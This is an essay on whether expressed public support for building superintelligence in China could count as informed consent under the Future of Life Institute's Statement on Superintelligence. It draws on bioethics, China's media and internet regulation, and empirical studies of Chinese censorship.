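# Censorship, state media framing and informed public consent to advanced AI in China

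## The demand for public support and China's system of information control

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would ban building the most powerful systems until the public supports it and other conditions are met. China is a hard case for these proposals. About one in six of the world's people live there, and Chinese companies are among the leading AI developers. The ruling Communist Party controls the press, blocks much of the foreign internet and holds internet companies responsible for what their users write. It also promotes AI as a national project.

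The AI in question is superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system roughly as capable as a person across a wide range of work. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build superintelligence. Many researchers fear that this would lead to loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system.

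*Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in the state-run China Daily with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives a short version of the argument. Developers might give a system goals that are close to what people want but slightly off. In a weak system the error does little damage, and somebody notices and fixes it. A system far more capable than people would pursue the same faulty goals with much greater effect, and Zeng warns that even a minor deviation could then lead to catastrophe. People might also understand too little of what the system was doing to step in. One standard method of instilling human values today is to have people rate a model's answers and train the model towards the answers they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail for superintelligence, and the usual reason is that people cannot judge work they do not understand. Zeng also expects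 a superintelligence to have its own consciousness, but the argument does not depend on that assumption.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known demand that the public have a say. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme risks, launched it on 22 October 2025. In one sentence, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should not end before scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead safely and under control, and before there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction.

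Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch the same day. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

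The two conditions are joined by "and", so the prohibition would stay in place until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public also supported it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the first condition well but leaves out the second, under which even a provably safe superintelligence would have to wait until people wanted it.

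It is less clear how anyone would tell that the public wanted it. The Statement does not define the public, say how much buy-in counts as "strong" or set out a procedure for asking. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), accuses technology companies of proceeding without "broad public consent". Consent is more demanding than "buy-in", since people can go along with something without having considered it and agreed to it. In the same release, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it objects.

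The institute's evidence came only from the United States, where it had commissioned a poll. In it, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure seems to count everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion and people who wanted only modest rules. If public support or opposition is this easy to overstate in a country with a free press and competing pollsters, it will be even harder to judge in a country without them.

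### Why the Chinese public counts

"The public" could mean humanity as a whole. This is the natural reading if the danger is extinction, because a system that had escaped human control would not affect only the country that built it. China's population, 1.41 billion according to Freedom House's *China*, is then too large a share of humanity to leave out. "The public" could also mean each country's own public, deciding for that country's developers. In that case, the support of the Chinese public would release Chinese companies from the prohibition. Both readings require working out what counts as public support in China.

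Chinese AI companies are serious contenders, and DeepSeek, the best known abroad, builds models that compete with American ones. The state has backed the industry for years. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) traces this support to a 2017 government plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, urged the government to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy. Once the leadership marks a technology as strategic, ministries, local governments, banks and private firms all come under pressure to promote it.

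On the surface, the Chinese public also seems to favour AI. Wang cites a survey of 47 countries in which the share of respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks was about twice as high in China as in the United States. China also has little of the organised opposition that AI companies face in the United States, where digital rights groups, unions, environmentalists and parents' organisations campaign against them and sue them. But it would be hasty to conclude from this that the Statement's second condition is close to being met in China.

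Wang attributes the absence of protest to "control, not consent". People cannot form the organisations that would turn private worry into public pressure, and the state censors opinions that run against its aims. Wang is a human rights advocate writing to persuade American negotiators, and the essay is an argument rather than a measurement of public opinion. Wang also acknowledges that complaints about job losses and scams appear in Chinese public debate, especially when people present them as a matter of responsible governance. The absence of protest could therefore reflect fear, missing information, real approval, or a mixture that differs from person to person. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of who decides what people in China can read and write.

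### The Party and the regulators

The Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department sits at the top of China's system of information control. The Party now prefers to call it the Publicity Department in English, though its Chinese name has not changed. Until 2018 it exercised part of its power through government ministries. According to ChinaFile's account at the time, a reorganisation that year gave the department direct control over the regulation of film, radio, television, book publishing and the news media, and merged the main state broadcasters into a single group under its management.

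Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that the Party owns news outlets, decides who may work as a journalist, harshly punishes critics of its leaders, and sends editors and websites daily instructions on how to cover breaking stories.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet regulator. The leadership created it in 2014 to bring order to a confusing set of Party and government offices, each with some claim over online content. According to the since-updated entry in China Media Project's *Ministry of Truth* (2012), the CAC works under a Party body that Xi leads, which rose from a "leading group" to a full commission in 2018. The CAC licenses online news, supervises the platforms and regulates the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

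### State media and commercial media

Three state outlets matter most here. *People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper. Xinhua is the national news agency and the official channel for authoritative Party and government news. *China Daily* publishes in English, mainly for foreigners, so its articles, including the interview with Zeng Yi, are weaker evidence of what ordinary Chinese readers see than articles in *People's Daily*.

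State Media Monitor's *China*, a survey of the country's state-linked media, covers 17 active organisations. None has an independent board, a charter that protects its editors or an outside body that hears appeals. Direct state funding is a poor guide to the degree of control. Xinhua received only about a third of its income directly from the state budget in 2025, yet it describes its staff in its budget documents as Party people first and Xinhua people second. *People's Daily* also reaches readers by a newer route, supplying selected text to companies that train AI models.

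Reporters in China have good reason to be careful. Reporters Without Borders ranked the country 178th of 180 for press freedom in 2026, above only North Korea and Eritrea, and counts more than 100 journalists in detention there. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted at least 50 in prison in December 2025.

China also has large commercial media companies. One example is Sina Finance, a business news site that carries a lot of writing about AI. Such sites are governed by CAC rules, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). The rules treat gathering news, reprinting it and running a platform for it as separate services, all of which require a licence. Only official news organisations, the units they control and bodies under the propaganda departments can obtain a licence to gather news. The rules also bar private capital from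 newsgathering, and China Briefing's *2025 China Market Access Negative List* shows that this ban is still in place. A commercial site with the right licence may reprint news, but only from central state outlets and others on an approved list, and it must name the source and not change the headline's meaning. The rules also apply to individual writers. WeChat's *Policy and Regulation Basis* tells users of the country's largest messaging app that they need a licence to publish news through a public account.

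The regulations define news as reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and other public affairs, and on sudden incidents. The definition doesn't mention science or technology, so a commercial site seems to have more room to publish an explainer on how a model works, or a translated essay by a foreign researcher on the dangers of AI, than its own reporting on the government's AI policy. How much room it has is uncertain, because officials could interpret "public affairs" to cover almost anything they disliked.

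The division affects how much one can infer from an article. When *People's Daily* prints a warning about superintelligence, someone with authority has judged it acceptable, but when the same warning appears on Sina Finance, one can safely infer only that nobody has taken it down yet.

### Platforms that answer for their users

Most people in China encounter public debate on platforms run by private companies. WeChat combines private messages with public accounts that work much like blogs. Weibo is a microblogging site similar to X, and on Zhihu users post questions and long answers. The law requires these companies to carry out much of the propaganda system's information control, although they are not part of that system.

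The main provisions are in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation of the law as amended in October 2025. A company that discovers prohibited information in a user's post must immediately stop transmitting it, delete it or otherwise dispose of it, prevent it from spreading, keep a record and report the matter to the authorities. The broad prohibitions cover incitement to subvert state power, false information that disrupts economic or social order, and anything that endangers the nation's "security, reputation, or interests". Companies must also collect users' real identities before letting them post, which makes it easy to identify anyone who posts prohibited information.

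A platform that fails in these duties ordinarily faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the fine rises to between 2 million and 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars), and regulators can close the site or revoke its licence. The managers responsible also face fines. State media reported the tougher penalties openly. Jiang (2025) described them in *China Daily* under the headline *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, which refers to the support for AI research that the same amendment added to the law.

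The article that sets these fines has no matching penalty for deleting too much, so a company unsure whether a post is lawful has an obvious reason to remove it, even if no official has objected to it. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how companies do this at enormous scale, using AI systems to scan posts as they arrive and human reviewers to settle the doubtful ones.

### The closed border

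Chinese regulators cannot order a foreign newspaper to delete an article, so the Cybersecurity Law requires them to have it blocked instead. The national filtering system, known outside China as the Great Firewall, blocks thousands of sites, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, YouTube, X and Facebook. Researchers have found that Henan province also runs its own filter. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (October 2026) still places China among the world's worst environments for internet freedom.

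The same firewall blocks foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Chinese users rely mostly on domestic ones, which are subject to their own content rules. Wang reports that censors have removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was turning into an "AI island". People can reach most blocked material with a VPN, software that routes their traffic through another country, and plenty of foreign writing on AI is legally available in translation. People without a VPN learn what the outside world thinks about superintelligence through publishers and platforms that the Party can instruct, fine or close.

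If most people in China said under these conditions that they supported building superintelligence, would that count as the strong public buy-in the Statement requires?

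## What informed consent requires of a whole public

What informed consent requires of a whole public depends on what makes anyone's agreement valid. Philosophers, doctors and courts have worked this out most fully for medicine, where a patient's agreement can turn what would otherwise be an assault into a treatment. Their account needs some changes before it applies to a country.

### Consent in medicine

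Most writers break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence to decide, and the consent itself. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), object that this list reflects medical convention and malpractice law more than the meaning of informed consent. A doctor about to have an operation may already know everything relevant, and can then give informed consent without being told anything. Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient must intentionally authorise a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. Patients don't need complete understanding or independence, which hardly anyone ever has.

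Someone who authorises an act gives another person the right to do it and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. Merely going along with an act does not authorise it. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, yielding to authority without giving permission.

Hospitals cannot directly observe what patients understand, so they follow rules about forms, disclosures and waiting periods. In practice, "informed consent" has come to mean whatever satisfies those rules. Faden and Beauchamp describe a North Carolina statute that made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not. The statute also covered patients who had received no information, provided a reasonable person would have agreed after hearing it. Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions need rules, but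 want them judged by how reliably they produce real authorisations. Similarly, a poll or referendum on superintelligence could meet any threshold that governments agreed on without showing that the respondents had authorised anything.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that consent has much to do with autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as well as independent ones. Her *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) gives a simpler reason for requiring consent: it provides reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. People must also be able to judge this for themselves. They can check for deception if they can get more information whenever they want it, and they know nobody is forcing them if they can withdraw their consent. Neil Manson and O'Neill developed this approach in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007).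 Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws from their book the argument that patients need ready access to the relevant information in case they suspect abuse, but don't need to have absorbed all of it.

Censorship is a problem on either view. On Faden and Beauchamp's view, it leaves people with less understanding and puts their choice partly under someone else's control. On O'Neill's, it takes away their means of checking what they are told. A reader who suspects that an official account of AI leaves something out has no way to confirm it when nobody is allowed to publish the missing part.

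### From one patient to a population

A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation. O'Neill concludes that informed consent is useless for selecting public health policies, because everyone in a town drinks the same water and officials cannot adjust its purity to each person's choice. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, points out that developers of a new technology could hardly identify everyone it might affect, and that requiring consent from each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. If superintelligence required everyone's consent, one person among eight billion could block it forever.

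Van de Poel discusses an attempt by the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger to save the idea with two substitute conditions. Someone must widely share the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. Then a group representing many people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk must consent on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether that group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member can again veto the technology, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent. Van de Poel prefers to start from the principle behind consent, respect for autonomy, and work out what it requires of a new technology.

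Some malaria researchers face this problem in developing gene-drive mosquitoes, whose modified genes are meant to spread through wild populations. A villager cannot opt out of a mosquito release. The World Health Organization's guidance therefore treats individual consent as inappropriate for the release itself and calls for "community authorisation", but there is no settled account of what that involves. Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, report that the participants replaced the word "consent" with "community agreement" because "consent" is tied to individual rights. Community agreement means permission to proceed on negotiated conditions, without an individual veto but with "all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval".

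The workshop participants also distinguished communities that bear substantial and immediate risks from the general public, whose agreement researchers might not need. This distinction hardly applies to superintelligence if the danger is loss of control, because everyone would belong to the first group.

How many people have to agree is a separate problem. Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when policymakers may treat a divided group as if it had consented. Agreement by a large fraction of the group is not enough when most of those who agree have nothing at stake. Suppose a million people who hardly ever take some unhealthy option vote to remove it, for the good of a few who take it often and want to keep it. Their number does not make it any more reasonable to say that the group as a whole has consented. Grill's final rules take into account people's motives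 and what they stand to gain or lose, as well as their numbers. These rules would matter for superintelligence too, if a majority who expected cheap medicine outvoted a minority who expected to lose their livelihoods. But no rule for combining individual agreements would help if those agreements were worth little.

### Four conditions

A public's informed consent can then mean broad agreement among people who meet, reasonably well, the conditions required of a patient and one more that is not required of patients.

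**Access to material information, including opposing arguments.** Information is material if it could change a reasonable person's decision. Eyal describes three legal standards for what doctors must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what the particular patient would. American and English courts have largely moved away from the professional standard, partly because they think patients should decide what is pertinent to them. Applying the professional standard to AI would let a ministry or an AI company decide what the public needs to know. The reasonable-person standard fits a public best because nobody can tailor disclosure to a billion people.

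A reasonable person would want to know how likely superintelligence is to go wrong, who would control it, who would benefit, and what the alternatives are. Much of this is unknown, which Van de Poel takes as a reason to doubt that informed consent can apply to experimental technology. However, according to Eyal, writers on medical consent generally accept that people can consent despite ignorance if they are ignorant only because the science is at an early stage. The patient does have to know about this ignorance. Experts disagree about how risky superintelligence is and have no agreed risk figure, so their arguments against each other are a large part of the information the public needs.

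**Understanding.** Participants in medical trials often overestimate the benefits and fail to grasp that the trial exists to produce knowledge, even after a clear explanation. O'Neill illustrates a subtler problem with a scandal at Alder Hey, a British hospital. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, because people consent to an act under a description and may not see what else the description covers. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that AI does more good than harm has not agreed to the building of superintelligence, even if current AI policy leads to it.

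**Freedom to refuse, and to say so.** Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. Medical ethics is often stricter. If a doctor asks a patient to join the doctor's own study, and the patient fears that refusing will lead to worse care, many would call the consent involuntary even though the doctor made no threat. A citizen who does not know whether criticising a national project is dangerous is in a similar position. The freedom also has to last. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a paper on letting the public report problems with AI systems already in use, treats consent of the governed as a continuing process that includes the power to revoke it. O'Neill concedes that some consent is irrevocable in practice, since a surgeon cannot put an appendix back. Consent to superintelligence might be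 irrevocable too. If humans could no longer correct or stop the system, withdrawing consent would achieve nothing, which makes the freedom to refuse beforehand more important.

**The ability to learn what others think.** Patients can decide without knowing what other patients want. In a collective decision, one person's refusal has almost no effect, and people who believe they are alone in their doubts have little reason to voice them. What someone wants may also depend on what others want. Grill notes that people would like to have some options for themselves but would much rather nobody had them than everybody. A person might back a fast national AI programme only because everyone else seems to. The Statement on Superintelligence seems to have been meant to address this kind of problem. Its preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence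 For Now*, says the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Doubts that millions of people hold privately are not common knowledge, and people who hide them may also tell pollsters the opposite of what they think.

How strictly to apply these conditions depends on the decision. Eyal concludes that the case for demanding consent procedures is stronger when an intervention is riskier, has more impact or is more controversial, and when the people carrying it out have more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A blood test needs little explanation. Superintelligence, which might cause human extinction, is close to the other end of the scale.

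### Buy-in, acquiescence and uninformed support

Acquiescence is going along with something without having agreed to it. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns against treating silence as tacit consent, because people would then count as consenting to everything they don't actively oppose. People may stay silent because they haven't noticed what is going on, because they are idle or cynical, or out of what O'Neill calls "frightened awareness that dissent has costs".

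Sincere but uninformed support differs from support expressed out of fear. Sincere supporters want the technology and would say so to a close friend, but they have never met the arguments that might have put them off. A truly anonymous questionnaire might get frightened respondents to reveal their real views, but uninformed respondents would give the same answers as before. So evidence that Chinese respondents were answering honestly would not show that their support was informed.

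Buy-in is broader and vaguer than either. It suggests some positive commitment, so silence alone should not qualify, but people can buy into a project for good or bad reasons. Both informed consent and sincere but uninformed support are kinds of buy-in.

### Three test cases

Informed consent requires people to know about the interests of those who describe the risks, as well as the risks themselves. A doctor might accurately explain every known risk of a new drug but not mention owning shares in the company that makes it. The shares do not change what the drug does to the body, but they give the patient a reason to ask for a second opinion before believing the doctor. *The Ethics of Decentralized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* reproduces the passage of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, that requires researchers to tell participants about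 their sources of funding and any possible conflicts of interest. Similarly, a public might read many accurate articles about loss of control of AI and still lack material information if nobody could write about what the government or the companies stood to gain.

A supporter might think that curing disease outweighs almost any risk, and still think so after hearing every objection. Under a rule like the North Carolina statute, her support might already count. Eyal discusses the related idea of "hypothetical consent", which can justify emergency treatment for unconscious patients, who cannot be consulted. But the public can hear the objections and answer for itself. John Stuart Mill also argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even of that. I don't think these objections settle the matter entirely. If researchers showed a representative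 group of Chinese citizens the strongest arguments on every side, and support did not change, that would be good evidence that censorship had not created the support, though it would not show that the rest of the population had consented. Without such evidence, nobody can tell how many supporters are like her.

The remaining case is a public that is fully informed but cannot refuse. O'Neill observes that prisoners and soldiers often have ordinary capacities to consent but cannot refuse, which undermines any consent they give. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* similarly distinguishes women who agree to sterilisation without the basic facts from women who have full information but no other way to limit their fertility, and more information would help only the first group.

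But consent may not always require an attractive alternative. Eyal gives the example of a very sick rich patient who takes an unpleasant drug because the only alternative is death, and whose consent seems valid. One proposed explanation is that consent fails when the person asking for it has unfairly taken the alternatives away, as a robber does who demands your money or your life. A government that punishes refusal does the same. People who reluctantly accept superintelligence because they expect a rival country to build it first are closer to the patient, so their consent may still be valid, at least if their own government has not invented or exaggerated the race.

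### The argument about China

These conditions support a short argument:

1. Public support for building superintelligence counts only if it is informed.
2. A public is informed only if arguments that dissent from the official view of the risks can circulate.
3. In China, those arguments do not circulate freely.
4. So support expressed in China does not count.

The argument shows only that Chinese people's expressed support does not amount to the permission needed to lift the prohibition. It does not imply that they secretly oppose superintelligence or that they are gullible. Most of them may be sincere, and it is consistent with the argument that many would say the same after a free debate.

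The argument also discounts support but not opposition, and there is a reason for this asymmetry. Eyal points out that in medicine, a patient's refusal of an intervention in the body is often binding even when the patient knows too little to give autonomous consent. The Statement similarly starts from a prohibition that support would lift, so the burden falls on those who want to build.

The third premise is empirical and a matter of degree. Zeng Yi's warning in *China Daily* shows that some risk arguments do circulate. But an argument can appear in English and not in Chinese, or in a journal and not on Weibo, or stay online for only a day. Censors may also allow discussion of technical dangers while removing criticism of the people in charge. If risk arguments circulate only partially, the conclusion holds only in part. Public support for a claim deserves more weight when people could openly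 dispute that claim.

### Is buy-in enough?

A critic can object to the first premise by quoting the Statement, which asks for "strong public buy-in" and does not mention informed consent. If buy-in means popularity, an enthusiastic public satisfies the condition regardless of what its newspapers leave out.

The wording of the one sentence that tens of thousands of people signed supports the critic. The organisers' press release mentions consent, and Hardin quotes Yoshua Bengio there as saying that the public should have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future, but the signatories did not sign the press release.

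The better reply rests on the purpose of requiring public buy-in. The Statement already has a separate condition about safety, so this one is presumably meant as a check on the people who want to build the technology. It would be a poor check if they could meet it by silencing their critics. A government that controlled the press could then lift the prohibition on its own companies by running a successful campaign, and the condition would bind only governments that tolerated opposition.

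This reply supports the rule that buy-in does not count if those who want it have obtained it by deceiving people, coercing them or keeping the objections from them. That rule is much closer to O'Neill's view than to Faden and Beauchamp's list, and the reply does not establish that buy-in requires everything on the list. The malaria researchers made a similar compromise when they gave up the word "consent" but still asked for informed approval. The weaker rule is enough for the argument about China, and a real public could meet it.

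### If no public is well informed

The more serious objection is that the argument would also rule out ordinary elections and regulation. Zwolinski (2011), in *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, notes that democracies require nothing like informed consent from voters, who need not know who the other candidate is, let alone what that candidate stands for or what the evidence says. Eyal observes that governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, even though these changes have large effects on how many people die.

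This complaint has a long history. Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that modern citizens act on simplified pictures of a world too large for them to know at first hand. Joseph Schumpeter held in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that people reason worse about politics than about their own affairs, and that the apparent popular will is largely manufactured, much as advertising manufactures tastes. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan explained that the problem persists because a single vote almost never changes the outcome, so voters have little reason to study the issues.

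AI companies can do some of this manufacturing, since they advertise, brief journalists, lobby politicians and know things about their systems that outsiders do not. The malaria workshop faced the same difficulty on a small scale. Its organisers asked whether outsiders should help to inform the communities, given the concern that only the technology's developers were doing so. If American support for superintelligence came from a public that had read little beyond company announcements, it is hard to see why it should count when Chinese support does not. If neither counts, the Statement's conditional prohibition might in practice be permanent.

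The objection also gives some support to a higher standard. Zwolinski finds the low standard for voters puzzling, because political decisions authorise force and affect other people, and asks whether it ought to be higher. Brennan thinks it presumptively unjust to subject people to high-stakes decisions that others have made incompetently. Neither view is a reason to worry less about an uninformed decision on superintelligence. Uninformed voting is usually excused on the grounds that voters can remove a bad government at the next election, but that excuse fails if the decision cannot be undone.

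Mill's argument in *On Liberty* offers a way to distinguish the two countries even though Americans are not experts. He argued that people are entitled to act on an opinion as true only while everyone else is free to contradict it. The test is whether mistakes can be corrected. When an AI company in an open society plays down a danger, a rival company, a newspaper or a former employee may say so, and opponents can fund their own campaigns. Hardin's employer, the Future of Life Institute, launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. By contrast, nobody may restore an argument that a censor has removed.

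I find this reply persuasive about publics and much less so about individuals. An American who never looks at the arguments and a Chinese reader who cannot find them may know the same amount, and neither has given informed consent. A public is different because its members divide the labour. Most people never read a safety report, but a few do, and they can alert journalists, politicians and their friends. Support that persists after these readers have raised objections is better evidence of informed consent than support that was never challenged. In O'Neill's terms, the American can get more information on request, and so has some means of checking for deception.

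The reply still has limits, because being allowed to correct an error does not mean that anyone will, or that the correction will reach many people. Well-funded companies can drown out critics they have no power to ban. Mill admitted that the freest discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and he expected it to help mainly calmer bystanders. His test is therefore a minimum. A country that passes it may still have a public too poorly informed for its support to count. Widespread support in a country that fails the test is not even evidence that the objections are weak.

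The test also applies to each argument separately. If Chinese scientists can freely dispute whether a superintelligence would escape human control, public opinion on that question meets at least this minimum. But if censors removed the arguments against giving the Party control of such a system, opinion on the first question would not show what people would think about Party control if they heard those arguments.

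## How censorship works and what it removes about AI

Whether public support for advanced AI in China counts as informed consent depends partly on which arguments about AI people there can find. Censors do not have to hide a subject completely to keep most people from learning much about it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in *Censored* (2018), divides their methods into fear, friction and flooding.

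Fear works only on people who know they could be punished, such as a blogger who keeps quiet because she expects to lose her account, job or liberty. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more tedious to reach, for instance when a search engine leaves out a page or the firewall blocks a site. Flooding surrounds unwelcome information with so much other material that few people notice it. Roberts argues that the Chinese government directs fear mainly at influential people and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else. Punishing ordinary readers would anger them and draw attention to whatever they had read, and few of them care enough about politics to overcome even a small obstacle.

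The three methods undermine different requirements of informed consent. Fear takes away people's freedom to refuse and to say so. Friction and flooding make material information harder to find, often without people realising it.

### From an order to a deletion

Some deletions begin with an order. *II. Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, reproduces one from August 2023 about a band called Slap. The authorities told platforms to delete the band's videos, lyrics, hashtags and encyclopedia entries, close its discussion forums and remove its merchandise. Posts attacking the band could stay, so anyone who looked it up afterwards would have found only one side. China Digital Times, a website that archives censored Chinese material, has published 718 leaked orders that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

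Platforms usually censor posts without a government order. They are liable for what their users post, but the government does not give them a full list of forbidden words, so each company compiles its own. Batke and Edelson think this suits the government, because a company with an official list could use it as an excuse for leaving up anything not on it, while a company without one has to guess. Officials also check how well companies guess. In 2020 the CAC hired an institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and measure how they responded.

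The software that scans new posts relies largely on keywords. Some stop a post on their own, and others only in combination. A censor at a large search engine told an interviewer that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only alongside "Xinjiang", the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. People used to get around the filters by substituting words that sounded the same or putting their text inside an image, but the larger companies now check for both. At the same search engine, the first line of human reviewers inspected more than 10,000 items a day.

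Machine learning has improved censorship software but has not replaced human reviewers. Law attributes this to what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". A censorship model learns from examples of dissent, and the more effectively a state frightens people into silence, the fewer examples the model has to learn from. The model also does badly with forms of protest absent from its training data, such as the blank sheets of paper people held up against COVID-19 restrictions.

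Platforms have also become more secretive about what they remove. By 2012 Weibo was letting some users believe they had posted successfully when nobody else could see their posts. WeChat stopped telling users about blocked messages in 2016, and Batke and Edelson report that by 2023 many popular platforms were hiding their censorship in similar ways. Discussing censorship can also be risky. HRIC's *Weekly Brief* reports that Weibo suspended more than ten accounts for "hyping the censorship of other accounts".

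This secrecy matters because people who lack some information can still consent, but only if they know they lack it. Readers who see a deletion notice know that something is missing and can be more cautious about the rest, while those who see filtered search results that look complete have no such warning.

Flooding shapes online discussion by adding or promoting content instead of deleting it. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes a rule, in force since 2022, that requires automated recommendations to "actively spread positive energy" and conform to "mainstream values". Officials also pose as ordinary users and write posts. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the government fabricated about 448 million such posts a year. King (2024), in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Government Information Controls*, calls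 their purpose "strategic distraction", as opposed to "engaged argument". The posts mostly praise the country or change the subject, and seldom answer critics.

### Criticism and collective action

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested two theories of what censors target. The first, which most observers used to assume, is that censors mainly remove criticism of the government. The second is that they look for collective-action potential, a message's capacity to help people organise or act together, whatever opinion it expresses.

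During the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before censors had reviewed them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The researchers collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors deleted roughly 13% of posts overall, usually within a day. A topic's sensitivity made surprisingly little difference. The deletion rate was 24% for the topics the researchers had judged most sensitive in advance and 16% for the least sensitive.

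The researchers learned much more from sudden bursts of discussion. They found 87 of them and traced each to a real event. For each burst, they compared the share of posts that censors deleted during the burst with the share they deleted on the same topic at other times. On average, the share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events involving protest or people who had organised protests, but 1 point lower during bursts about government policies and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

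Whether a post criticised or supported the state made little difference to whether censors deleted it. In three collective-action events, including Ai Weiwei's arrest, they deleted about 80% of the posts that criticised the state and about 80% of those that supported it. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of each. Censors left up a post that called the one-child policy "the brutal policy that farmers hated the most". They deleted a post that praised the government's efforts to protect homeowners and condemned a man who had set off bombs in Fuzhou after losing his home to demolition. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused panic buying, and censors removed that too.

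There were two exceptions, pornography and criticism of the censors, which had high deletion rates throughout the six months.

The 2013 study could not track posts that software had blocked before they appeared. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, addressed this by submitting their own posts. They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts between April and July 2013. The posts varied in whether they concerned protests or other collective-action events, and in whether they supported or criticised the government. The researchers randomly decided which account would submit which combination.

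Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no consistent difference, even when it named particular officials. Automatic filters held back 40% of posts, and 63% of those never appeared, so the sites suppressed about a quarter of posts at this stage alone. The filters were crude and, if anything, stopped slightly more posts supporting the government than opposing it.

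If the same pattern holds for AI, an essay arguing that superintelligence could kill everyone would probably stay online, even if it criticised government policy, but censors would quickly remove a call to demonstrate outside a data centre. People would have reasonable access to the arguments but would find it harder to learn what others thought. They can discover that others share a doubt by seeing many people voice it at once, and censors intervene most heavily in such bursts when protest might follow.

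### How far the finding still holds

King and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure self-censorship or the effects of arrests and threats. They thought the discussions they missed were probably the ones the government cared about most.

Other evidence suggests that censors tolerate less criticism than these two studies imply. *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (2015) examined the lists of banned words on four Chinese social video platforms. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, all four lists covered both criticism and collective action. They included the names of current leaders and insults such as "Communist gangsters". The findings may be compatible, since a keyword list shows only which words the software flags, and King and colleagues found that human reviewers often overruled the software. Even so, readers would not see any criticism of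 the leadership that stayed blocked.

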